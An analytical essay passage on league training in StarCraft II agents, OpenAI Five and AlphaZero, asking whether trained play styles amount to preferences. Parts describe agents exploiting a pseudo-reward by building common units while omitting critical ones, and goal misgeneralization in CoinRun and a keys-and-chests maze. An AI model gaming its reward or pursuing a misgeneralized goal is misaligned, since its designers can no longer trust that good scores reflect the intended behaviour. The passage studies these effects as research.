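The extra workers could have a similar explanation. If opponents often attack workers, a player with more of them can lose a few and still keep the economy going. But nobody has tested this, and because DeepMind didn't publish the agents' individual objectives, we can't rule out that an agent built many of one unit because it was rewarded for doing so. Records of human games would help here too, since comparing worker counts at each minute would show how unusual AlphaStar's economy was.

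Players also differed on how human AlphaStar seemed. In January, MaNa described "a very human style of gameplay". In October, the professional Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said that its strategies and style were "entirely its own" and credited the league. They were judging different versions, and both had advised the project. Their comments are useful descriptions of its play, but neither player could see how the same agent would have played without the league.

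### Fewer kinds of units

The final Protoss agent used a narrower range of units when playing against itself than the imitation agent did. Vinyals and colleagues' plot of the units that Protoss agents built during the league shows that exploiters quickly tried different combinations, while the main agents changed more slowly.

The narrowing was especially clear when AlphaStar played Zerg against Zerg. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) counted the units in AlphaStar's public games. In all its Zerg-against-Zerg games, AlphaStar seems to have used just four unit types besides workers: Zerglings, Roaches, Ravagers and Queens. It added a few others only against the other two races.

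The human games AlphaStar learned from showed a wider range of units than this. Han and colleagues worked with more than 300,000 human games between two Zerg players and found that these often included Hydralisks, Lurkers and Mutalisks. AlphaStar's narrow choice of units therefore probably developed after the imitation stage. However, AlphaStar played only 120 public games as Zerg, many of them against other races. The human players also varied widely in skill, and the best may use fewer types of unit than the rest.

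The game itself may favour this combination. Han and colleagues' agent also preferred Roaches, Zerglings and Ravagers when it played against itself. The two agents came from different teams and had networks of very different sizes. But both had learned from human games and trained in a league, so their shared preference could come from the training instead. Counting the units in games between top human players would show whether those players also favoured this combination.

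### A smaller league that settled on early attacks

Han and colleagues at Tencent built TStarBot-X to test how AlphaStar's method works with less computing power. Their agents played only Zerg against Zerg, on one map. Their first league copied AlphaStar's design, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. It generated training data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate.

The main agent became stronger but lost its variety. In several attempts it settled within days on either an early Zergling rush or an early Roach push. The exploiters also used few kinds of units and upgrades. This happened even though the agents had started from human games and were still penalized for departing from human-like play.

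So neither human data nor a league guarantees variety. Han and colleagues suspect that their agents didn't explore enough. Their imitation agent was weaker than AlphaStar's, and an exploiter that was reset to it had too little time to catch up with the main agent. When exploiters can't threaten the main agent, training puts much less pressure on it to learn new defences.

To make the league more varied, the researchers trained six copies of the imitation agent further, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy. One learned from games with Mutalisks, a flying unit, and another from games where a player attacked with workers at the start. New exploiters began from these specialised copies. Some exploiters could also continue from an earlier exploiter that still won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent.

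After a week of training, the exploiters in the new league used many more kinds of units, buildings and upgrades than those in the copied league, and the main agent was harder to beat. This is good evidence that the design of the league affects variety. But the new league had different starting points, longer-lived exploiters and a different division of computing power, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from human strategies.

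The full run lasted 57 days, and its main agents won 35 of 36 games against four highly ranked human players. One of these players praised the agent's "diverse strategies across matches". But in half of the games, the agent received a z from a human game, so part of this variety came directly from human play.

Without z, the main agent still changed its units to suit its opponent. It built many Hydralisks against Mutalisks and more Overseers against Lurkers, which can attack from underground. But Han and colleagues had written training rules that encouraged it to prepare to build Hydralisks or aircraft after seeing enemy aircraft, and to make an Overseer to detect Lurkers after seeing them. The agent's play therefore also reflected advice from human experts.

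An agent's play can narrow even when it hasn't found the best strategy. The agents in the copied league narrowed their play early and lost to the later design. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found something similar in language models that play games, though these models learn very differently from AlphaStar. Many of them were weak players but still repeated a few lines of play. Training on examples made the models stronger but often reduced their variety, so imitation doesn't always broaden an agent's play.

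### Exploiters with assigned strategies

Another Tencent team tried a more direct solution, giving exploiters specific human strategies to practise. AlphaStar had given such strategies, encoded as z, only to its main agents. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues, describes the system, ROA-Star. The team grouped human build orders by similarity and drew 193 strategies from the groups.

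Some exploiters practised strategies that often won games for the main agent. They started from the main agent's current network and looked for mistakes in how it carried them out. Others started from the imitation agent and practised strategies that the main agent followed badly. The rest had no assigned strategy, like the exploiters in AlphaStar.

Huang and colleagues also trained a copy of AlphaStar's league for ten days with the same computing power as ROA-Star. They scored the variety of strategies among each league's exploiters, based on the units and technologies the exploiters used. ROA-Star scored 0.229 and the AlphaStar copy scored 0.002. ROA-Star's main agent won 44% of games against its hardest opponent from either league, while the AlphaStar copy's main agent won 1% against its own hardest opponent. The two main agents' average win rates were closer, at 84.1% and 70.2%.

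These results apply to Protoss on one map, and the copy had far less training than the original AlphaStar. ROA-Star also had other improvements. But in shorter experiments that changed only the exploiters, even assigning them random human strategies made the main agent harder to exploit, and choosing the strategies carefully worked better. TStarBot-X and ROA-Star both broadened a league by adding more human strategies, which suggests that much of the variety in such a league depends on human games.

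Variety can also come from the reward. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) describes a method for finding weaknesses in the ice hockey game NHL26 by training agents one after another and giving them no reward for scoring in ways that earlier agents have already found. A domain expert judged that the agents discovered weaknesses like those human testers had identified. However, scoring a goal is a much smaller problem than playing a full game of StarCraft II, and it's easier to define how two ways of scoring differ.

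### When an agent only appears to follow z

Huang and colleagues found that an agent could earn much of AlphaStar's pseudo-reward by building the common units in a human build order and leaving out the critical ones. If the agent omits one special building from a 20-item order, the edit distance is only 1, but the intended attack may be impossible without that building.

They changed the reward so that an exploiter earned it for each correct item only until its first mistake, and they added a training term that pushed the exploiter towards the item it had missed. They tested this on six build orders that the main agent had followed badly. With AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards, the exploiters never completed the final item in the correct sequence. With the new method, they completed it in 50% to 80% of the games in which they had built everything before it.

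AlphaStar's main agents may therefore have practised fewer human strategies than the list of z values suggests. They trained much more than these exploiters, so they may eventually have learned some of the difficult strategies. But an agent that received a z from a human game didn't necessarily play the strategy that z described.

### Fading exploiters and missing scouts

AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. Their agents also improved against 17 test strategies from outside the league, including a Photon Cannon rush.

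Huang and colleagues also saw the exploiters become less successful in their own copy of AlphaStar but have a different explanation. They think the exploiters could no longer find the weaknesses that remained. They point out that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar in its public games with uncommon strategies such as a cannon rush. Those losses support their view, although the exploiters' decline could also be partly due to improvement in the main agents.

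Huang and colleagues also observed that AlphaStar rarely sent units to scout the enemy. They trained a version of it to predict the opponent's strategy and rewarded it for finding information that improved the prediction. This version found new enemy buildings sooner. It still favoured the same order of advanced buildings but changed it more readily to suit its opponent. Against one attack built around Stalkers, a common Protoss ground unit, its win rate rose from 22% to 52%.

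An agent can therefore be strong at StarCraft II and still scout more than AlphaStar did. A reward for winning gives an agent a reason to scout, but the benefit may come minutes later and be hard to trace back to the scouting. The new version received both the prediction and the extra reward, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

Repeated games gave humans another way to find an agent's fixed habits. Three professionals each played ROA-Star 20 times and could study its earlier games during breaks. It won most of the first games, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played, and it finished with 32 wins and 28 losses. AlphaStar's test on Battle.net used anonymous accounts and didn't measure how well it would perform against players who could study it this way.

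## Is a play style a preference?

If a preference is a stable pattern of choice, a play style is a preference almost by definition. On stricter definitions, most of these habits, most clearly AlphaZero's sacrifices, look more like ways of winning than things the programs want. OpenAI Five's pursuit of gold is the most likely exception, because its training rewarded gold whether or not the gold helped it win, but OpenAI has not published a test that would settle whether it is one.

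### Four accounts of preference

Economists often define a preference by choice alone. Someone who regularly takes tea when coffee is also available prefers tea. This idea, *revealed preference*, needs no access to anyone's thoughts, so it applies equally to people, companies and programs. Suppose an agent can choose between any two options in a set, and whenever it chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C. Then one can give every option a number such that the agent always chooses the higher number. AlphaZero nearly fits this description, because it gives each position a single number, its value.

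Revealed preference attributes preferences too easily. Any program can be described as perfectly pursuing the goal of making exactly the moves it makes. Choices also don't show why someone wants an option. For example, a person who always carries an umbrella in the rain may do so only to stay dry, not because they like umbrellas.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett considers how to predict a chess computer's next move. In principle, one could work it out from the physics of the computer's circuits or from its program. An opponent at the board can do neither, and does better to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position and will pick a sensible move. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. In his view, a thing has beliefs and desires relative to someone who predicts it in this way, and the same is true of people.

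Dennett gives an example that is very close to a play style. A designer of chess programs complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark predicts the program's play well, although no line of its code contains such a rule. "AlphaZero likes to sacrifice" could be true in the same sense. But "AlphaZero wants to win" already predicts the sacrifices that improve its chances, so adding that it likes to sacrifice is useful only if this predicts other sacrifices too.

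A more demanding account treats a preference as a state inside the agent that represents possible outcomes, ranks them and causes the choice. This explains why people change their behaviour when they learn something new, such as a better weather forecast. AlphaZero has roughly this kind of state. Its value estimates rank positions by expected result, and its search uses that ranking to choose moves. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar also estimated values, but mainly for training, to judge whether an action had turned out better than expected. In a match, they chose actions using the probabilities their networks produced.

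Sceptics think that talk of preferences adds nothing to the explanation that training made certain actions more likely in certain situations. On this view, a hero attacks a tower because attacks in similar situations often led to reward during training. This account relies only on what we know training does. If it is right, habits should sometimes continue in situations where no sensible goal would call for them.

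### The means-or-end test

People want some things for their own sake and choose others only as a means. We can tell the difference by checking whether they still choose the thing when it is no longer useful. Someone who carries an umbrella only to stay dry leaves it at home on a sunny day. For a game-playing agent, the test is whether it keeps a habit that no longer helps it win.

A habit is weak evidence of a preference if it doesn't lower an agent's chance of winning. AlphaZero's captures of its own queen in winning positions, for example, barely affected its chances. An agent shows that it wants something for its own sake only if it accepts a lower chance of winning to get it. Even then, it may have misjudged the position, but more search should make a misjudgement less likely without weakening a real preference.

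AlphaZero's sacrifices look like a means to a better result rather than something it values for its own sake. In the earlier pawn example, material and attack affect its choice only by changing the expected result. The queen sacrifice that Schut and colleagues studied also fits this reading, because it would lose without a particular pawn move by the opponent, and AlphaZero provoked that move first.

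A network's habits can also differ from the aim of the whole program. The caution that Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela's network sometimes worked against winning, but the search usually corrected it.

OpenAI Five's gold collecting is harder to classify. Suppose its team has almost destroyed the enemy's ancient 20 minutes into a game and could win at any moment. At the final horizon of 840 seconds, waiting a minute reduces the discounted bonus for winning by about 0.34 points. If each hero uses that minute to collect 300 more gold than the enemy heroes do, it earns about 0.65 points, even after the decay of rewards over the game. Waiting therefore earns more reward, even if it raises the chance of losing by up to about 3 percentage points.

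A team that wanted only to win would end the game as soon as it could. If OpenAI Five regularly delayed winning to collect more gold, it would be treating gold as worth having for its own sake. Gold would look like a means to winning if the team finished promptly, even though its training rewarded it for collecting gold. Berner and colleagues don't report which it did. Its quick second win against OG, in 21 minutes, doesn't settle the question, because it might have been able to finish sooner.

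A preference for destroying towers is harder to test because a team normally has to destroy some of them to reach the ancient. The best evidence would be a detour to a tower in another lane when the way to the ancient was already open.

Any preference AlphaStar has for a strategy depends on z, the summary of a human game that it could receive as an input. With a different z, the same network plays a different strategy. But training sometimes rewarded the main agents for following z whether or not this helped them win, so following z could have become a goal in itself. One could test this by giving AlphaStar a z whose strategy works badly against its opponent and seeing whether it abandons that strategy.

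### OpenAI Five's ranking of heroes

Berner and colleagues write about their agent's "preferences" among heroes, such as the high value it placed on Sniper. These preferences are estimates of the chance of winning. OpenAI trained a small extra part of the network to predict the winner throughout each game. At the start, games differ mainly in which heroes are on each team, so the prediction measures how good the matchup is.

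With 17 heroes, there are 4,900,896 possible matchups, and OpenAI predicted the result of each one. The program that selected the heroes then looked for the choice with the best predicted result, assuming the opponents also made their best choices.

Earthshaker ranked low because the agent played him badly. It had trouble with the geometry of his Fissure ability, which raises a wall of rock, so he did worse than other heroes in training games. If the agent had learned to use Fissure well, its estimate for Earthshaker would probably have risen, and the selection program would have picked him more often without any change to the goal.

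Because the estimates come from self-play, they also assume that both teams play like OpenAI Five. In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the humans' first pick. The estimate stayed the same when the humans later chose Riki, which meant that he was their best available choice by the program's calculations. But Berner and colleagues note that humans play Riki very differently from OpenAI Five, so the estimate may have been a poor guide to how OG would do with him.

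On the revealed-preference account, the selection program and its estimates together prefer Sniper to Earthshaker, but only as a means of winning. The model that produced those estimates also gave the team that starts in the Radiant corner of the map a 54% chance of winning if it picked first, and it would be strange to call that a preference for that corner.

### Reading tower attacks from the agent's memory

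Berner and colleagues also asked whether their agent plans to attack a tower or simply does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. To investigate, they trained small networks to predict from each hero's memory which enemy buildings that hero would soon help destroy. This memory consists of thousands of numbers that the hero's copy of the network carries from one step to the next, summarising what it has seen so far.

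The small networks learned from what happened later in training games. Training used segments of about 30 seconds, so the outcome a network was predicting often came after the segment ended. In those cases, the network learned to match its own prediction at the end of the segment. It had learned to make that later prediction from the next segment, so information about what eventually happened spread back to earlier moments.

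The predictions also shrank the further away the event was, with a horizon of two minutes. A hero certain to help destroy a tower in two minutes would get a prediction of about 0.37, the same as a hero with a 37% chance of doing so immediately. The rises and falls are therefore more informative than the exact figures.

The errors in these tower predictions never changed the agent's main network. OpenAI had not trained the agent to make its plans readable, but its memory contained information about upcoming attacks.

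In the first game against OG, two of OpenAI Five's heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, attacked a tower, and their predictions rose. The predictions fell back to zero after human players chased them away. Creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later. In another attack, all five heroes were close to destroying a tower when a few human heroes came to defend it. Most of OpenAI Five's heroes chased the defenders some distance away, and their predictions dropped.

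The memory clearly held information about what each hero was likely to do, and this information changed with the situation. This is weaker evidence of an intention, because an intention has to help cause the action. A spectator who saw two heroes beside a damaged tower could also predict an attack without intending to join it. One could test for an intention by changing the numbers in the memory that predict an attack and seeing whether the hero turns away, but Berner and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

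In the second attack, most of the heroes left a tower that was about to fall, which suggests that destroying towers wasn't an overriding goal. This doesn't show that they left in order to win, though, since killing the defenders would also have earned a reward.

### Does an agent pursue its reward?

The forum essay *Two notions of a goal* discusses an argument by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, that reward is not what a trained agent tries to get. His argument starts from what reward does in training. In the kind of reinforcement learning that OpenAI Five used, rewards determine how much training strengthens or weakens the actions that came before them. When a hero kills a creep and gains gold, training strengthens whatever in the network led to the kill, such as recognising a weak creep and moving towards it. This process does not require the network to represent the reward itself.

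Training also strengthens habits that merely coincide with reward. If the exit of a maze is always the only red object, an agent that looks for red objects gets the same reward as one that looks for the exit, so a high score doesn't show what the agent is pursuing. Turner says an agent pursues reward only if it would reliably choose to get the reward and leave the task undone rather than complete the task for no reward.

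*Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between a success metric, which measures how well an agent is doing, and a target state, which the agent tries to bring about. Once training stops, the agent can still act towards its target states, but the success metric no longer changes how it behaves. For example, OpenAI Five could still try to collect gold against OG even if nobody was calculating its reward.

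Others reply that some agents do pursue their reward, and they often cite AlphaZero as an example. One contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* points out that the search favours moves with a high average value, which estimates the result. The longer the search runs, the more lines it can follow to the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. If the network overrated captures, enough search would correct the mistake. The same contributor mistakenly says that AlphaZero plays random games to the end during its search, which only the original AlphaGo did.

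A supporter of Turner can answer that most of AlphaZero's simulations stop long before the game ends. The search then relies on the network's estimate, so AlphaZero is pursuing a high estimate, which may not lead to a good result. For example, the Go programs that misjudge ring-shaped groups can choose a losing position because they rate it as good.

This disagreement is partly about words. AlphaZero plans towards positions that it evaluates highly, and it learned to evaluate them from the results of earlier games. Its reward matches the result exactly, so no ordinary game could show whether it was pursuing the reward or the result. Its search matters for its style because it can reject a sacrifice once it finds that the sacrifice loses. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had no such search, so Turner's argument fits them better.

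Even without a built-in search, though, training can produce an agent that adapts when the reward changes. *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives an example with two options, left and right, only one of which is rewarded. A network with no memory learns to choose left and keeps doing so after the reward moves to the right. A network that can remember its past rewards may learn to switch after a few failures, without further training.

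The number of failures in a row the network should accept before switching depends on the odds that the two options have swapped. Suppose the better option pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and there is initially a 1% chance that they have swapped. Each failure is four times as likely if they have. The odds of a swap are therefore 64 to 99 after three failures in a row and 256 to 99 after four, so the network should switch after the fourth. An agent that does this behaves as if it wanted the payment, even though it was trained with the same general kind of method as OpenAI Five.

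AlphaStar's response to z is a real example of similar flexibility. OpenAI Five's training did less to encourage this flexibility, because its reward table was mostly the same from game to game.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made small games to apply the means-or-end test. They trained their agents with proximal policy optimization, the learning method OpenAI Five used. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

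Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them for a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

Another of their games is a closer parallel to OpenAI Five's pursuit of gold. The agent moves through a maze of keys and chests. It earns a reward only for opening a chest, which takes one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory.

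OpenAI Five earned rewards for gold, so it could more easily have come to value gold for its own sake. But its training was also more varied. Gold matters a great deal early in a game and very little in the last few seconds, so the agent had some chance to learn when gold was no longer useful.

In CoinRun, when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could reach coins anywhere in it.

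However, habits that look like goals don't all have the same source. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour over shape, so the preference must have come from something else, such as the network or the learning method.

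Langosco and colleagues also found that an agent's value can differ from what the agent seems to pursue. In CoinRun, the value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and having a coin there made no noticeable difference. The researchers then replaced the wall at the end with one the agent could walk through. The value was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there.

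If the value function had been guiding the agent, the agent should have stopped at the wall or turned back. This makes it risky to infer the preferences of OpenAI Five or AlphaStar from their value functions. The value function is a better guide to AlphaZero's preferences because AlphaZero's search uses it to choose moves.

Later experiments support doubts that the CoinRun agent learned to seek the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent reached a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent could have done slightly better just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

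Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help improved its results, but when the method for deciding when to ask relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after something had gone wrong. Further investigation suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, the coin played no part in the agent's decision, and the agent didn't weigh it against the end of the level.

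The CoinRun experiments show that an agent can pursue something consistently and skilfully out of trained habit, without an internal ranking of the alternatives. They don't show that OpenAI Five failed to represent winning, because CoinRun is far simpler than Dota 2 and its standard training levels didn't require the agent to notice the coin.

### Looking ahead inside Leela's network

A choice is harder to dismiss as habit when it depends on what the agent expects to do later. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Jenner and colleagues, looked for such choices in Leela's network, run without its usual search. It used puzzles that the network solved correctly and that are hard to judge without considering future moves.

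One of the researchers' methods was *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's internal activity to see what effect it has. They ran the network on the original position and on a slightly altered one. Then they copied the activity for a single square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the correct move. The drop was unusually large for squares that later moves in the solution would use.

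Jenner and colleagues also switched off a single link that appeared to carry information about a later move, and this too had a large effect on the network's choice. This test, which has no counterpart for the tower predictions, shows that the network uses the information it contains about future moves to choose the next one. If the solution gives up a rook to prepare a later checkmate, a network that works this way is choosing the sacrifice as a means to the checkmate.

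In their study, Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. They could not describe exactly how the look-ahead works, and they note that chess may encourage it more than other tasks do.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, with evidence that it considered more than one possible sequence. But the look-ahead varied greatly from position to position. The internal-state account also requires the network to rank the outcomes of different sequences, which is not quite the same as considering several of them.

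Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on puzzles that an earlier layer had solved but the full network got wrong, to find out whether the look-ahead had failed or been overridden. They concluded that learned habits had overridden it. A network can therefore contain both planning and habits that sometimes override it, so a single account of preference need not fit all its choices.

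### Measuring goal-directedness

Langosco and colleagues also tested a way to calculate the probability that an agent's behaviour is goal-directed. It compares two explanations of the agent's path through a grid: that the agent was heading for some square, or that it was a *device* following a fixed rule without a goal. An agent that found the real goal and one that went to where the goal had been in training each had at least a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for an agent that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

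This method can distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one with no goal. But someone first has to list the possible goals, and the calculation becomes impractical in large games.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, an idea similar to Dennett's intentional stance. It measures how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a winning move and a losing one. If it always picks the winning move, its score for the goal of winning is ln 2, or about 0.69. The score falls to 0.37 if it picks the winning move 90% of the time, and to 0 if it chooses at random.

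*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also addresses the problem that any behaviour perfectly fits a goal invented to match it. One can consider only goals about things other than the agent's own actions, such as the state of the game. This would allow "win" or "have more gold" but exclude "make exactly these moves".

One could adapt this method to test whether a play style is also a preference. For AlphaZero, one would predict its moves by assuming that it cares only about the result, then predict them again with a small bonus for positions where it is behind in material. If the bonus improved the predictions, and still did when AlphaZero searched for longer, this would suggest that it valued sacrifices for their own sake. If the improvement disappeared with more search, misjudgement would better explain the sacrifices.

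*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares how likely an agent's policy is under two methods of generating policies, one of which produces more goal-directed policies. If the policy has a probability of 1 in 100 under the more goal-directed method and 1 in 10,000 under the other, the ratio is 100. A high ratio can suggest that the agent is pursuing some goal, but it doesn't by itself identify the goal.

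*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates effort from ability by comparing an agent's performance with what the agent could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 0 means random performance and 1 means full use. For example, if random play earns 20 points and full use of an agent's abilities would earn 60, an agent that earns 50 scores 0.75.

The 2025 paper applies this to language models that build towers of blocks. A model that is bad at measuring blocks may fail to build the tallest tower but still be fully goal-directed, because it made full use of the abilities it had. Similarly, OpenAI Five's poor results with Earthshaker don't show that it was less goal-directed when playing him.

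### Habits from the reward and habits from self-play

The case for calling a habit a preference is stronger when the habit comes directly from the reward. OpenAI Five earned points for gaining gold and destroying towers even in games it lost, so training could encourage these habits beyond the point where they helped it win. If it did collect gold even when this made it less likely to win, both revealed preference and the intentional stance would support saying that it preferred gold. The internal-state account would also require evidence that it represented gold as valuable and acted on that representation. The agent that kept collecting keys shows why we shouldn't assume this from behaviour alone.

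A habit that comes only from self-play starts out as a means of winning, because it is rewarded only for helping to beat the opponents in training, but it can continue after it stops helping. For example, OpenAI Five might keep looking for group fights against humans who split up, because its own copies had rarely exploited the habit. Lack of experience would explain this just as well as a love of fighting.

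More training against opponents who punish the habit could show whether it came only from self-play or the reward directly encourages it. A habit that came only from self-play should fade once it starts to lose games, but one that the reward directly encourages may survive even if it makes winning somewhat less likely. Suppose that 20 minutes into a game each hero can gain 300 more gold than the enemy heroes, and that the game will end ten minutes later. At the 840-second horizon, the reward for that gold would offset a drop of about 13 percentage points in the chance of winning.

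AlphaZero's search can reject a bad sacrifice during a game, even if AlphaZero hasn't learned to avoid it by losing games in training. This is the best reason to think that its sacrifices are a means of winning rather than a preference, even though self-play helped produce them.
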